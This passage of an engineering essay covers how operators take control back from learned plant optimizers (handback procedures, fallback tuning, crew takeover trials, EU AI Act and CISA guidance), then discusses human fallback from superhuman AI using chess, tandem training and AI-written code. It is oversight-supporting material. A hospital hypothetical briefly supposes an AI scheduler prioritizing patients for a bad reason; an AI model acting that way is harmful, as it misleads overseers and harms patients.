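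Switching in two steps can also help. *Data-driven stabilization of an oscillating flow with LTI controllers* (2024) first runs a complex controller until the flow settles, then switches to a simplified version of it. The second switch is smooth because both controllers produce similar outputs from the same history. A learned optimizer and APC lack this similarity, so matching their outputs at the switch doesn't keep them matched a minute later. Bumpless transfer prevents a jump in the valves, but the incoming controller can still be wrong for the conditions.

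### Freeze, switch in place or retreat

There are three basic ways to hand back the column at 112 degrees.

| Handback | What the operator gets | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze the valves and release them | A column at 112 degrees with nothing correcting it | A unit that settles by itself, with a wide margin |
| Switch to APC in place | A column at 112 degrees under automatic control | APC that works at 112 degrees |
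| Retreat to 100 degrees, then release | A column at familiar conditions with its usual margins | An automatic layer that works all the way from 112 to 100 |

Freezing is the fastest option and needs no other controller. It suited Yokkaichi, where returning to conventional operation meant adjusting two valves that the operators had run by hand for years. It is a bad choice for a unit that can run away or that needs constant corrections to stay stable.

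Switching to APC takes one control cycle and gives the operator time to think. However, the column is still at 112 degrees, so if APC also fails, the operator has to control it manually at that difficult operating point. A retreat avoids this problem but takes the longest.

The best handback usually combines the last two. APC takes over at 112 degrees, steadies the column and brings it back to 100 before an operator puts any loop on manual. If the optimizer is sound and APC is untested at 112 degrees, the optimizer should bring the column back to 100 and APC should take over there.

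### A retreat that takes 24 minutes

Suppose the temperature may change by at most 0.5 degrees a minute, because faster changes would upset the next unit. Returning from 112 to 100 degrees then takes

12 / 0.5 = 24 minutes

When the plant is running steadily, this is no problem, and an operator could even back the plant off by hand with a series of small steam corrections.

Suppose a disturbance hits the unit just as the optimizer stops and leaves only 3.5 minutes to act, as in the runaway reactor with little spare cooling. The 12-degree retreat takes 24 minutes at the permitted rate, so 3.5 minutes covers only 1.75 degrees. The typical operator in the earlier takeover example moved the first valve after 6.5 minutes. So nobody can make this retreat by hand, and an automatic layer has to start correcting the disturbance within seconds. The 3.5-minute deadline holds only if nothing corrects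 the disturbance. If the automatic layer succeeds, it has the full 24 minutes for the retreat, and the operator has the same time to find out what happened.

If cutting the feed by 10% frees some heating or cooling capacity within two minutes, APC should do that before it starts the temperature ramp. The engineers also have to check the conditions along the way. A column can be safe at 112 and at 100 degrees but come close to a limit at 106, for example because the reflux and the steam don't fall at the same rate. They can check by simulating the whole retreat, with disturbances at several points along it.

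If neither APC nor the regulatory loops can hold the unit at 112 degrees, nothing can bring it back from that temperature when the optimizer fails, and no handback procedure will help. The optimizer should never have had permission to run the unit at a temperature that conventional control can't hold.

### When the fallback has the wrong tuning

A fallback that has worked for years at 100 degrees may fail at 112. A control loop's gain margin is the factor by which the process can respond more strongly before the loop becomes unstable. A loop with a gain margin of 2 becomes unstable once the process responds more than twice as strongly, even if nothing else changes.

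In a simplified example, a controller corrects the steam every ten minutes, after its previous correction has taken full effect. The process gain G is the number of degrees that one point of steam adds, and the controller changes the steam by k points for each degree of error. After each correction, the error is

new error = (1 − G·k) · old error

At 100 degrees, G is 0.4. The engineers chose k = 2.5, so that G·k is 1 and a single correction removes the whole error. The error shrinks as long as G·k is below 2, so the gain margin is 2. At 112 degrees, G is 0.9 and G·k is 2.25. Each correction now overshoots, and the new error is −1.25 times the old one. An error of 1 degree becomes −1.25, then 1.56, −1.95, 2.44 and −3.05 degrees. An operator who has just switched to this loop sees the temperature swing further every ten minutes and may blame the plant, although the loop is causing the swings.

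APC has the same weakness, because its model comes from data at the old conditions. Suppose the temperature must fall by no more than 0.5 degrees a minute during the retreat, and APC targets that rate. Its model still uses a response of 0.4 degrees per point of steam valve movement, so it closes the valve by 1.25 points a minute. The column's actual response is 0.9 degrees per point, so the temperature is soon falling by about 1.1 degrees a minute, more than twice the permitted rate. APC corrects some of this error by comparing its predictions with the measurements, but the next unit may already be upset by then.

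Engineers can fix the simple loop with a compromise setting or with scheduled tuning. With a compromise of k = 1.5, each correction leaves 40% of the error at 100 degrees and overshoots by 35% of the error at 112 degrees. The loop is stable at both temperatures, but somewhat slower than before at its normal conditions. Scheduled tuning changes k with the operating point, from 2.5 at 100 degrees to 1.1 at 112. *Regional System Identification and Computer Based Switchable Control* (2012) describes a small example, a hot-air blower with a separate PI controller for each of three operating ranges. The designers kept the three sets of constants close together so that switching controllers caused hardly any jump.

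If a schedule depends on the temperature and the temperature sensor fails, the loop uses the wrong constants as well as the wrong reading. The engineers should base the schedule on a different measurement where they can, or have the loop fall back to the compromise value when the sensor looks doubtful.

Engineers still have to test the fallback wherever the optimizer may run. For the column, they could simulate a switch at 100, 103, 106, 109 and 112 degrees, each at low and high feed, and then confirm a few of the hardest cases on the real unit with extra staff present. They can also check APC while it is on standby by having it keep predicting the temperature from the optimizer's valve moves. If the real temperature responds twice as strongly as predicted, the plant no longer has a fallback at that operating point, and the optimizer should return to where the predictions were good. This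 check works only if the valves move enough to produce a measurable response.

### Google's return to ordinary rules

The most detailed public accounts of an exit from learned control come from cooling systems. MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) reported that a Google program had taken direct control of data-centre cooling that year. DeepMind said operators could leave AI control at any time, and the on-site rules that had previously run the cooling would take over smoothly. If the program violated a safety constraint, the system moved to a neutral state automatically. DeepMind also kept the program within a narrow range of conditions, accepting smaller energy savings, and planned to widen the range later. It did not describe the neutral state or say how long transfers took.

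In Luo and colleagues' 2022 account of cooling at a university and a commercial building, the learned program wrote setpoints for the building's existing rule-based controller, which remained available as a fallback. The rules were in control by default, and the program's recommendations had no effect until an operator of the building-management system flipped a switch. Control returned to the rules automatically if the program violated a constraint by more than a tolerable amount or failed to produce an action. The researchers and Trane, which supplied the building-management system, could each switch the program off if they were uncomfortable with its recommendations. After such a manual exit, someone at Trane had to flip the switch again before the program could resume.

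The two buildings also practised the exit regularly, because the researchers alternated daily between the program and the ordinary rules for three months to compare them fairly. Each building therefore returned to the rules roughly 45 times, or a few fewer where the trial paused. The researchers excluded the first two hours after every switch from their analysis so that the effects of one controller didn't count towards the other. An operator should likewise not judge a fallback by its first few minutes, when it is still dealing with much that the optimizer caused.

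Luo and colleagues don't report how smoothly these transfers went, so the count shows only that frequent exits were practical. The fallback rules were also better tuned than usual, because the companies had worked on them before the trial, yet they still sometimes broke the limits set for the program. A building that gets too warm for an hour is also a much smaller problem than a flooded column.

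There is some dispute about what kind of controller Google ran in its own data centres. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) accepts the two buildings as a real case of reinforcement learning but not the data centres, because they lack a public primary source. Luo and colleagues write that their core algorithm is similar to the one that cooled the data centres, which is fairly good evidence that it was learned control. The savings are less certain. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) recounts critics' objections that Google's 40% figure from 2016 had no peer review and that others couldn't reproduce it. The same paper cites a better documented 17.9% cut in cooling costs at Google's data centres with model predictive control. Model predictive control is the usual kind of APC, so a middle stage between the learned program and the plain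 rules would have been feasible.

It isn't clear whether Google still cools its data centres this way, so the 2018 and 2022 accounts are best read as descriptions of past practice. Data Centre Magazine (2026) describes the system in the present tense and as running across the whole fleet, but it is a trade magazine and Google doesn't seem to have confirmed this. Google's current data-centre page, *Driving sustainable innovation for society*, reports its fleet's 2025 efficiency but doesn't mention AI control of the cooling. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) describes the 2016 figure as still the industry's best-known benchmark, but warns that such savings are not always comparable.

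### A planned handback

Operators take control back from the optimizer on purpose for maintenance, sensor calibration or practice. The steps for the column could be as follows.

1. **Decide.** The shift supervisor picks the time and the stage to stop at, and avoids the hour around a shift change.
2. **Check the fallback.** The control engineer confirms that APC's output matches the actual valve positions and that its recent predictions have been good.
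3. **Announce.** The operator tells the control room, the field staff and the next unit: "The optimizer leaves the column at 14:24. Until then it is cooling the column to 100 degrees."
4. **Retreat.** The optimizer lowers the temperature by 0.5 degrees a minute from 14:00. At 106 degrees the operator compares the valves with the forecast and pauses the ramp if they differ.
5. **Switch to APC.** The operator watches the column until it has settled, which may take longer than the retreat did.
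6. **Go to manual if needed.** The operator takes one loop at a time and waits for the column to settle before taking the next.

When stepping down takes a long time, people may assume that advanced process control (APC) is already running the column, so the display should show which controller is in charge at each step.

### A handback forced by a bad sensor or a lost connection

Here the automation has to act before a person can decide, so it follows rules for an automatic exit that the supervisor and the engineers approved months earlier.

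A bad sensor affects every controller that uses it. If the optimizer has been acting on a temperature that reads 5 degrees low, switching to APC won't help if APC uses the same reading. The system should step down to the highest stage that doesn't depend on the suspect sensor. APC may continue without that measurement, or one loop may go to manual at its last good valve position while the rest stay on automatic. The last good position is the one before the sensor failed, which can be quite different from the position a few minutes into the fault.

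When readings were missing for a short time, the cooling program that Luo and colleagues tested used a recent measurement from the same sensor. Other faults were harder to handle. Sensor readings also jumped, got stuck at one value or drifted out of calibration, and the team discovered some of these problems only through close monitoring or after the program had lost control. Comparing two sensors, or a sensor with a simple energy balance, catches more of these faults than checking for missing data.

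If the connection fails, the optimizer can't report it, so the local control system has to detect that messages have stopped. If the optimizer sends a message every minute and the local system takes over after three missing messages, a unit with 3.5 minutes to act has 30 seconds left. A signal sent every five seconds only to confirm the connection would leave more than three minutes under the same rule. A controller that runs on a five-minute cycle, as in the two buildings, couldn't protect such a unit without a faster layer below it.

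The order for the column would be:

1. The local system rejects the optimizer's commands and switches to the chosen fallback without a jump.
2. It sounds an alarm and displays the reason, the controller in charge and the next automatic step, for example: "Connection lost. APC holding 112 degrees. Retreat starts in 2 minutes."
3. The operator checks the suspect readings and may stop or delay the retreat. If nobody responds, the retreat begins.
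4. The operator informs the supervisor and the next unit.

The two-minute pause in step 2 makes sense only if APC can hold the column at 112 degrees for that long. If that is doubtful, the step-down should begin immediately.

If the connection comes back, the optimizer must not resume control. It may have no record of several changes the fallback controller made, and an operator who has just begun to understand the situation doesn't need another change of controller.

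### A handback that the operator starts in doubt

Sometimes the optimizer does something the operator can't explain, even though nothing has visibly failed. The operators at Yokkaichi who phoned to ask whether they could stop the AI were in this position. The operator at the panel should be allowed to stop the optimizer without asking anyone or proving that something is wrong. Trane, for example, was allowed to switch off the cooling program because of discomfort alone.

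Leaving the optimizer early is usually cheap. If each degree is worth $5 an hour, as in the back-off example, running the column at 100 degrees instead of 112 costs $60 an hour, or $480 for an eight-hour shift. If an undetected fault would spoil $50,000 of product, leaving is worth the cost when the chance of a fault is above about 1%. An operator who has doubts probably thinks the chance is higher than that.

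The exit itself should be one button that switches to APC in place and then starts the retreat:

1. If there is time, the operator checks what the display forecasts for a switch to APC.
2. The operator presses the button and says aloud, "I've taken the optimizer off the column. APC has it."
3. A colleague reads back the controller and the operating point from the screen.
4. The operator leaves the valves alone for the first few minutes, unless a limit is close or the temperature is swinging more and more.
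5. The operator calls the supervisor and the control engineer, who save the optimizer's inputs and outputs for the investigation.

Step 4 is needed because a worried operator tends to correct at once, when APC will already be correcting the same disturbance, and the two corrections together can start an oscillation. If the temperature swings grow, the fallback may be the cause, and the operator should put that loop on manual, with the valve near the middle of its recent positions. If the unit runs away without constant correction, the operator should follow the emergency procedure instead.

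Managers can easily ruin this arrangement by requiring operators to write a report after every exit that turned out to be unnecessary, because the next operator will then wait for proof that an exit is needed. A plant should still count these exits, since a high number suggests that the optimizer's moves or its display need work.

### Before the optimizer comes back

An operator should always switch the optimizer back on by hand. *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) collects 361 requirements from 14 standards, reports and papers on people working with robots, and gives a person's authorization of restarts after failures as a typical example of human control. The same idea suits a plant, with different conditions for switching the optimizer back on after each kind of exit.

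Before returning control to the optimizer after a planned handback, the operator needs to check only that the work is complete, the column is steady and the optimizer's outputs match the actual valve positions. After a sensor fault or a lost connection, somebody also has to repair the cause and test the repair, and the connection should run without a gap for a set period, such as an hour. If an operator stopped the optimizer because they doubted it, the control engineer has to explain the odd behaviour, and that operator should hear the explanation. If nobody can explain it, the optimizer can keep making recommendations without controlling anything, as it did before it was first approved.

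The optimizer should restart at 100 degrees, even if it was at 112 when it stopped, and stay near 100 for the rest of the shift. Then, if the fault recurs, it will happen at a temperature where the operators have experience and the fallback has run before.

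## Testing whether operators can take over

To test whether its operators can take over, a plant must first specify the crews, the starting states, the fallback and the result that counts as success. For example, it could test whether each of its five shift crews can bring the column from any state the optimizer visits to steady operation or a safe shutdown without crossing a constraint. The plant should run this test before the optimizer takes control and repeat it while the optimizer is in use, because both the optimizer and the crews change.

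### Choosing the starting states

Engineers can take starting states from the optimizer's logs or, before commissioning, from simulated runs that include disturbances. For each state, they calculate how long the plant would take to reach a limit if the optimizer stopped and nobody acted.

A random sample can easily miss the dangerous states. Suppose the plant is less than 15 minutes from a limit for 5% of the time the optimizer runs it. Thirty randomly chosen states would include one or two of these near-limit states on average, with a 21% chance of including none. Engineers should therefore draw most of the sample, perhaps 20 of the 30, from the near-limit states.

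Testers who run extra trials under hard conditions have to correct for this when they estimate the overall failure rate. Suppose crews fail in 4 of 20 trials run during disturbances and in none of the other 10, a raw failure rate of 13%. If disturbances take up 5% of operating time and the optimizer is equally likely to stop at any time, the estimate is 5% × 20% = 1%. But optimizers probably stop more often during disturbances, when the plant is close to a limit. If half of all stops happen during disturbances, the estimate rises to 10%. A plant therefore needs good records of when its optimizer stops as well as trial results.

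### Running and scoring a trial

The trials should include several kinds of failure. In some, the crew gets ten minutes' notice that the optimizer will stop. In others, the optimizer stops without warning, or keeps running on a false sensor reading that the crew has to detect. A few trials should have no fault, to show how often crews switch off an optimizer that is working correctly. Published return-to-manual experiments can't replace these trials because those experiments didn't start from operating points that an optimizer had chosen.

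The test should use the crews who normally work each shift, including nights, with their usual staffing and other units to watch. Engineers who helped build the optimizer would probably do better than the people who will have to take over.

The score should include constraint violations, the time to stable control and whether the crew chose to shut down in time. Control counts as stable once every controlled variable has stayed within its limits for a set period, such as 30 minutes, with some valve travel left.

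Suppose a column floods 12 minutes after the optimizer stops, and a shutdown takes 4 minutes to take effect. The crew has to start the shutdown by minute 8 unless the pressure drop is already falling.

| What the crew did | Column flooded? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Got the pressure drop falling by minute 7 | No | Pass |
| Started the shutdown at minute 6 | No | Pass, with lost production |
| Kept adjusting valves and got the pressure drop falling at minute 11 | No | Fail |
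| Started the shutdown at minute 10 | Yes | Fail |

The crew that succeeded at minute 11 still fails because, for three minutes, it had no safe fallback if its corrections didn't work. A test that counted only violations would have passed the crew. Engineers should write down the pass criteria before the first trial, since it is easy to excuse a failure afterwards.

### What a number of clean trials proves

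If crews fail with probability p, the chance that n independent trials all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The table gives the exact bounds.

| Trials without a failure | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
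| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

A single failure in 30 trials raises the bound from 10% to about 15%.

Whether a 10% failure rate is acceptable depends on how often operators have to take over. With two unexpected stops a year, 10% means one failed takeover every five years, and 1% means one every fifty. To show that failures happen less than once in 1,000 years, the plant would need about 6,000 trials without a failure. No plant can run that many with human crews, so protection at that level has to come from interlocks and other automatic systems.

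### Why thirty trials can count as one

The formula assumes that the trials are independent. Suppose one crew in four misunderstands the reflux valve and fails every time, while the other crews never fail. If one crew runs all 30 trials, there is a 75% chance of seeing no failures. With 30 different crews, that chance would be about 0.02%.

Thirty successful takeovers with a stuck steam valve don't show whether a crew can take over when a temperature sensor fails. Crews also learn a scenario by repeating it, so engineers should report first attempts separately.

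A rough correction for repeated trials with the same crews is

effective trials = n / (1 + (m − 1) · ρ)

where m is the number of trials per crew and ρ measures how similar one crew's results are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If five crews do six trials each and ρ is 0.5, the 30 trials count as about 8.6, and the upper bound rises from 10% to about 30%. If ρ is 1, they count as only five.

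Most plants have only a few crews, so they can't get hundreds of independent human trials. They can take the delays and valve moves from the trials they do run and use them in the scripted takeovers described earlier, which can start from thousands of simulated states. This covers many more of the plant's states, but the evidence about how operators act still comes from a few crews.

### Simulators, live returns and manual entry

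Crews can fail safely only in a simulator, so takeovers in the hardest states have to be tested there. The simulator's main weakness is model error, especially in states the plant has never been in.

Suppose the simulator of the runaway reactor uses a time constant of 5 minutes but the real value is 3, so the real deadline for a takeover is 6.2 minutes, not the simulated 10.4. A crew whose cooling takes effect after 8 minutes would pass every simulator trial but always be too late at the real reactor. Three hundred trials without a failure would show a failure rate below 1% in the simulator, but every trial would have used the wrong time constant.

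Engineers can reduce this risk by varying the uncertain values between trials and requiring crews to succeed with pessimistic values. For a state the plant has never been in, a pass in the simulator justifies a supervised trial on the real plant, but not unattended operation.

Planned returns to manual control on the live plant can reveal problems that a simulator leaves out, such as a sticking valve or a supervisor who doesn't answer the phone. But staff usually pick a quiet hour, warn the crew and avoid states close to a limit. Twenty returns without a failure put the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at about 14%, and only for those easy conditions. Planned returns may be more valuable as a check on the simulator. Engineers can start the simulator from the same state, repeat the crew's valve moves and compare its temperatures with the real ones.

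When operators enter recommendations by hand for months, as in the six-month review phase at ENEOS, they show that they can reach and hold many of the optimizer's settings. But they are already in control, so they don't have to take over or catch up on what the optimizer has been doing. They can also refuse odd recommendations, and the optimizer can't make moves every few seconds. Once it controls the valves directly, it may move the plant into states that operators had refused to enter, so those states are good starting points for simulator trials.

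After commissioning, the plant can keep testing without disturbing production. Once a month for each crew, engineers can copy the column's current state into the simulator at the end of a shift and have the crew take over there. The crew then starts with the understanding of the plant it had when its shift ended. Five crews would complete 60 trials a year, though these would count as fewer than 60 independent trials.

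### What the rules require

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act and the main official guidance on AI in industrial control both call for operators to have the means to take over, but not for a demonstration that they can do so.

Article 14 covers AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires that people be able to oversee such a system effectively while it is in use. The provider must enable them, "as appropriate and proportionate", to understand the system's limits, detect malfunctions and override its output. They must also be able to bring it to a halt in a safe state with a button or similar procedure.

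Article 14 doesn't specify a trial, a time limit or a pass rate. A provider could argue that a stop button and clear instructions are enough, even if no crew has ever used them. A regulator could reply that oversight isn't effective if the crew can't control the plant afterwards, and that an optimizer hasn't halted in a safe state if the column then floods. The Act's separate duties on testing and on companies that use AI systems may also give regulators grounds to ask for more. The Act requires companies to support their staff's AI literacy, but an amendment reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) states that they don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

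Many learned optimizers may not be high-risk. A system can qualify as high-risk by being a safety component of a product that is covered by certain EU laws and needs a safety assessment by an outside body. These laws cover pressure equipment and equipment for explosive atmospheres, both common in chemical plants. Since July 2026, the Act has excluded systems used solely for performance optimization, unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

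The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give the example of software that makes household gas appliances burn fuel more efficiently. Its purpose is to save energy, but it is a safety component if its failure could produce carbon monoxide or cause an explosion or fire. By the same reasoning, a column optimizer might qualify if it could release flammable vapour, but would not if it could only spoil product. It is less clear whether an optimizer for a whole unit is part of any one regulated product, or whether independent interlocks remove enough of the danger to exclude it.

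The Act also lists high-risk uses, including safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, but chemical production isn't on the list. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, explains that under the draft guidelines, the company using the system must also have official status as a critical entity. In the examples on the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page, an AI pressure sensor in a water network is high-risk, but software that optimizes an electricity grid by forecasting demand is not, because other systems handle the core safety functions. The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission published the draft in May 2026, before the July amendments.

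The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, they now start on 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and on 2 August 2028 for systems built into products. The Commission may still limit some requirements, including Article 14, where product law already gives equivalent protection. For machinery, the Commission has to write the relevant requirements into the EU's Machinery Regulation instead, with effect from August 2028, according to Steptoe, another law firm.

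McCann FitzGerald add that listed systems in use before December 2027 are exempt unless their design changes significantly or a public authority uses them. It isn't clear whether retraining an optimizer counts as a significant change.

The guidance closest to a plant's needs is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, issued it in December 2025 with other US agencies and partners from six more countries. They recommend failsafe mechanisms that return a process to conventional automation or manual control, and thresholds for when to do so. They also recommend that a plant's safety and incident procedures include ways to bypass or replace the AI system. They warn that staff may lose manual skills, and that when AI controls equipment directly, problems can escalate before operators notice them.

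CISA and its partners also recommend testing first on dedicated test equipment, then on more realistic systems, and only then on the live plant. This guidance is voluntary, and the tests cover the AI system rather than the crew's ability to take over from it. A plant could follow all of the guidance, and arguably comply with Article 14, without ever having tried a takeover.

### When to test again

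Trial results apply only while the optimizer, plant and crews stay much the same. The table gives possible criteria for repeating the trials.

| Change | Check | Repeat the crew trials if |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Simulate the new optimizer under the same disturbances as the old one | It spends more time near a limit, moves valves faster or visits untested states |
| Wider limits | Recalculate the time to each limit in the new range | Always, before the optimizer may use the new range |
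| New, repaired or worn equipment | Compare valve responses with those in the simulator | A response is outside the range used in the trials |
| New fallback, display or alarm | Walk through the takeover procedure | Any of the crew's steps change |
| New staff or little practice | Check the training records | A crew has a new panel operator or has had no trial for six months |

Simulation alone can show that retraining has made takeovers riskier. In the earlier example, crews failed 20% of the trials that began less than 15 minutes from a limit, and the optimizer spent 5% of its time there. If the retrained optimizer spends 8% of its time there, the estimated failure rate rises from 1% to 1.6%, assuming stops are equally likely at any time. If the optimizer also enters states where no crew has been tested, the old trials can't be used to bound the failure rate in those states.

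CISA and its partners warn that changes to a production process can make an AI model less accurate. A new heat exchanger, for example, may make the optimizer more likely to fail at a time when the simulator operators use for practice has also become less accurate.

Repeated retraining can also use up the margin through changes that are each too small to require new trials. Engineers should therefore compare each new version with the one the crews last took over from, not with the previous version.

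## What plants suggest about human fallback from superhuman AI

One proposal for keeping highly capable AI safe is for people to switch off a system that fails or misbehaves and do its work themselves. Plant operators do this when they take over from a learned optimizer, and they can switch it off and still fail to run the plant in the state it left.

The problems Bainbridge described, such as lost practice, hidden faults and the impossible task of monitoring a better decision-maker, would recur with any AI system that does work people used to do. The time pressure recurs only in some kinds of work, such as running a column, which can flood within minutes of losing its controller. A half-finished translation does not deteriorate while a person takes over.

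### The argument in four steps

1. People use the system because it outperforms them.
2. It therefore brings the work to states that people would not have reached.
3. Holding those states may take the system's ability.
4. Removing the system can therefore do harm, even if the off switch works.

Suppose a hospital can carry out 100 operations a day. Human planners book 85 and keep 15 slots free for emergencies and delays. An AI system predicts emergencies and delays better than they do and rearranges the bookings every few minutes, so it can book 97. Managers then discover that it has been prioritizing some patients for a bad reason, and they switch it off. The planners need 15 free slots a day but now have three. If the system has filled the next ten working days, they have to postpone 12 operations a day, or 120 in total. As in the back-off example, the system increased output by using up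 the margin that people need.

The argument doesn't apply to every system that outperforms people, because some are only cheaper. If the AI had booked the same 85 operations as the planners, the planners could take over with their usual margin, although they would be out of practice. Better performance doesn't always lead to unfamiliar states either. In Gu and colleagues' hybrid controller, most of the improvement came from settings an operator could have entered by hand.

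The weakest step in the argument is the inference that people can't maintain a state because they couldn't have reached it without the AI. A mathematical proof that no human would have found remains valid after the AI is turned off, and a new drug keeps working, but somebody has to keep rearranging the hospital's schedule. The argument therefore applies mainly to states that need continual skilled correction.

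Even then, removing the system does serious harm only if nothing else can maintain the current state and people can't return it to a workable one in time. Cutting back to 85 operations a day would be a loss for the hospital, but its planners can do it without superhuman skill. An operator of the runaway reactor may not have time to bring it to a workable state. A working off switch is therefore weak evidence that human fallback will succeed, though this doesn't mean fallback will always fail.

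### Chess engines with weaker partners

A chess player who copies a computer's move often can't find the right moves to hold the resulting position. *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a strong engine could learn to avoid leaving a weaker partner in such positions.

Each team consisted of a strong chess engine and a weak one. A coin toss before each move decided which one played it, and they couldn't consult each other. The weak engine was Maia, which here imitated human players at about the 20th percentile of an online chess site. The opposing team paired the same Maia with Leela, a superhuman engine that plays as if it will make every later move itself.

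The researchers built three engines that take the partner into account. The "tree" engine searches ahead using Maia's evaluations of moves and positions. The "expector" picks the move with the best expected result, allowing for who might make each of the next two moves. The "attuned" engine is a version of Leela trained further on 10,000 of these shared games. The table shows each engine's share of the points, with a draw counting as half a win.

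| Strong engine | Sharing a game with Maia, against Leela and Maia | Alone against Leela |
|---|---|---|
| Tree | 56.5% | 0.5% |
| Expector | 66.5% | 14.0% |
| Attuned | 55.0% | 12.5% |
| A second Maia | 7.5% | 0.0% |

All three adapted engines beat Leela's team, although Leela easily beats each of them alone. The last row shows that resembling the partner isn't enough. In the expector's games, its own moves lowered its team's winning probability slightly more than Leela's moves lowered the other team's (1.37 percentage points per move against 1.16). But its partner's moves lowered it much less than Leela's partner's moves did for the other team (3.37 against 4.21). The adapted engines also won in a second format, in which the strong engine chose the type of piece and Maia chose the move.

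These results are less encouraging for a plant than they look, because part of the gain came from setting traps for the weak opponent, and a plant has no opponent. When Hamade and colleagues restricted the expector to helping its partner, its score fell from 66.5% to 57.0%. The attuned engine, the only one of the three that needed training, showed no immediate helping effect.

The strong engine also usually came back soon. Maia had a 1 in 1,024 chance of having to make its team's next ten moves alone, whereas an operator who takes over may be alone for the rest of the shift. The adaptation was specific to the partner. The expector designed for Maia scored only 44% when paired with a different kind of weak engine at Maia's level. An optimizer trained around one scripted operator might likewise leave the plant in states that suit the script but not the actual crew.

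West, Anderson and colleagues (2025) later tried the same idea with language models in *Tandem Training for Language Models*. They call a solution intelligible to a weaker model if that model can take over at random points without causing failure. They trained a small model that was good at school maths by letting a weaker one write random parts of its answers and rewarding only correct results. Before this training, the stronger model used a special notation in 99% of its answers. It stopped using it within 20 training updates and remained more accurate than the weaker model.

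*Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports a test in which a stronger and a weaker model took turns writing one reasoning step each on maths problems. A problem counted as solved if any of four attempts succeeded. By that measure, the pair achieved 99.8% of the stronger model's solo score after tandem training and 94.3% after ordinary training, so ordinary training left little room for improvement on these problems. The weaker partner was a program in all of these experiments, so they support the idea of training for handovers but don't show that a person could take over.

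### Code that people may have to maintain

Software is probably the best current example of people relying on AI for work they may have to resume. *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Anthropic's AI model, Claude, wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged into its codebase in May, up from the low single digits before February 2025. A typical engineer there now merges eight times as much code per day as in 2024, although Anthropic warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

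If Claude became unavailable, the existing code would keep running, but difficulty would come with the next fault or necessary change. Anthropic reports that its staff correct Claude or take over from it less and less often, but this doesn't measure how well they would manage without it. One employee had not written any code for about five months. Another said that on days when everything breaks, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." But many staff think Claude's code is now about as good as human code, by a standard that includes whether another engineer can understand it and build on it. Anthropic, which sells Claude, doesn't report a test of maintaining the code without AI.

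The engineers of Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, kept AI-written code close to the code they already knew. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Sumner describes how about 64 copies of Claude at a time translated 535,496 lines from the programming language Zig into Rust. The new version passed every existing test 11 days after work began. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. He had Claude follow the old code closely and leave improvements for later, so that the team could still maintain the new version. He says anyone who understands the original also understands the translation.

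This is the software version of keeping an optimizer in the familiar region, and it worked well enough for real use. Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding program, which suggests that the new version is running on a very large number of computers. But most of the 19 known regressions (things that used to work and then broke) came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, one check also performed a necessary update, which was lost because Rust leaves that kind of check out of the finished program. A programmer who relied on experience with Zig could easily miss this, much as an operator can be misled by a valve whose effect has reversed.

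Sumner works for Anthropic, and his team still uses Claude to find and fix faults. The case therefore shows how a team can make it easier for people to take over, but it doesn't show that they have done so. Rereading the roughly 780,000 lines of Rust would take one person about 3,900 hours, or about two working years, at an assumed 200 lines an hour.

Reviewing each change as it arrives could keep people's knowledge current, but people at one company with a lot of AI-written code are doing less of it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is a study of 802 developers at a software firm whose management wanted to double output with AI. By April 2026, AI had written about 90% of the proposed changes. The number of changes had grown 3.1 times and the number of reviewers only 1.5 times.

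| Share of proposed changes | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The share of changes that developers later had to undo did not rise. That is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but it doesn't show who could repair the code without AI. He and colleagues did not measure how easy the code is to maintain, but they cite a controlled experiment by Borg and colleagues (2026) in which developers who later extended code that others had written with AI found it no harder to maintain. This is closer to a takeover test, but the people who wrote that code with AI presumably understood it at the time.

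AI may not be the only reason people review so little code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organizations and found that people reviewed AI-written changes less often than other changes, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. Weighting the results by contributor eliminated the gap. Among contributors who run fleets of AI agents, the review rate fell below 30%, but it had been only about 50% before such tools were in use. Studies summarized in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) had mixed results. One found that people often steer the AI instead of reviewing its code independently, while another found that they go through 11.8% more rounds of review with AI-written code than with human-written code.

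Some companies don't want humans to review code at all. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) quotes a rule from the software company StrongDM: "Code must not be reviewed by humans." If people at such a company ever have to take over, they will start with code that none of them has read.

A company could test its own fallback by having engineers fix 40 recent faults without AI. It would pick the faults at random, half from AI-written code and half from human-written code. The results would show how much longer repairs take without AI and whether AI-written code is harder to repair.

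### Stopping without taking over

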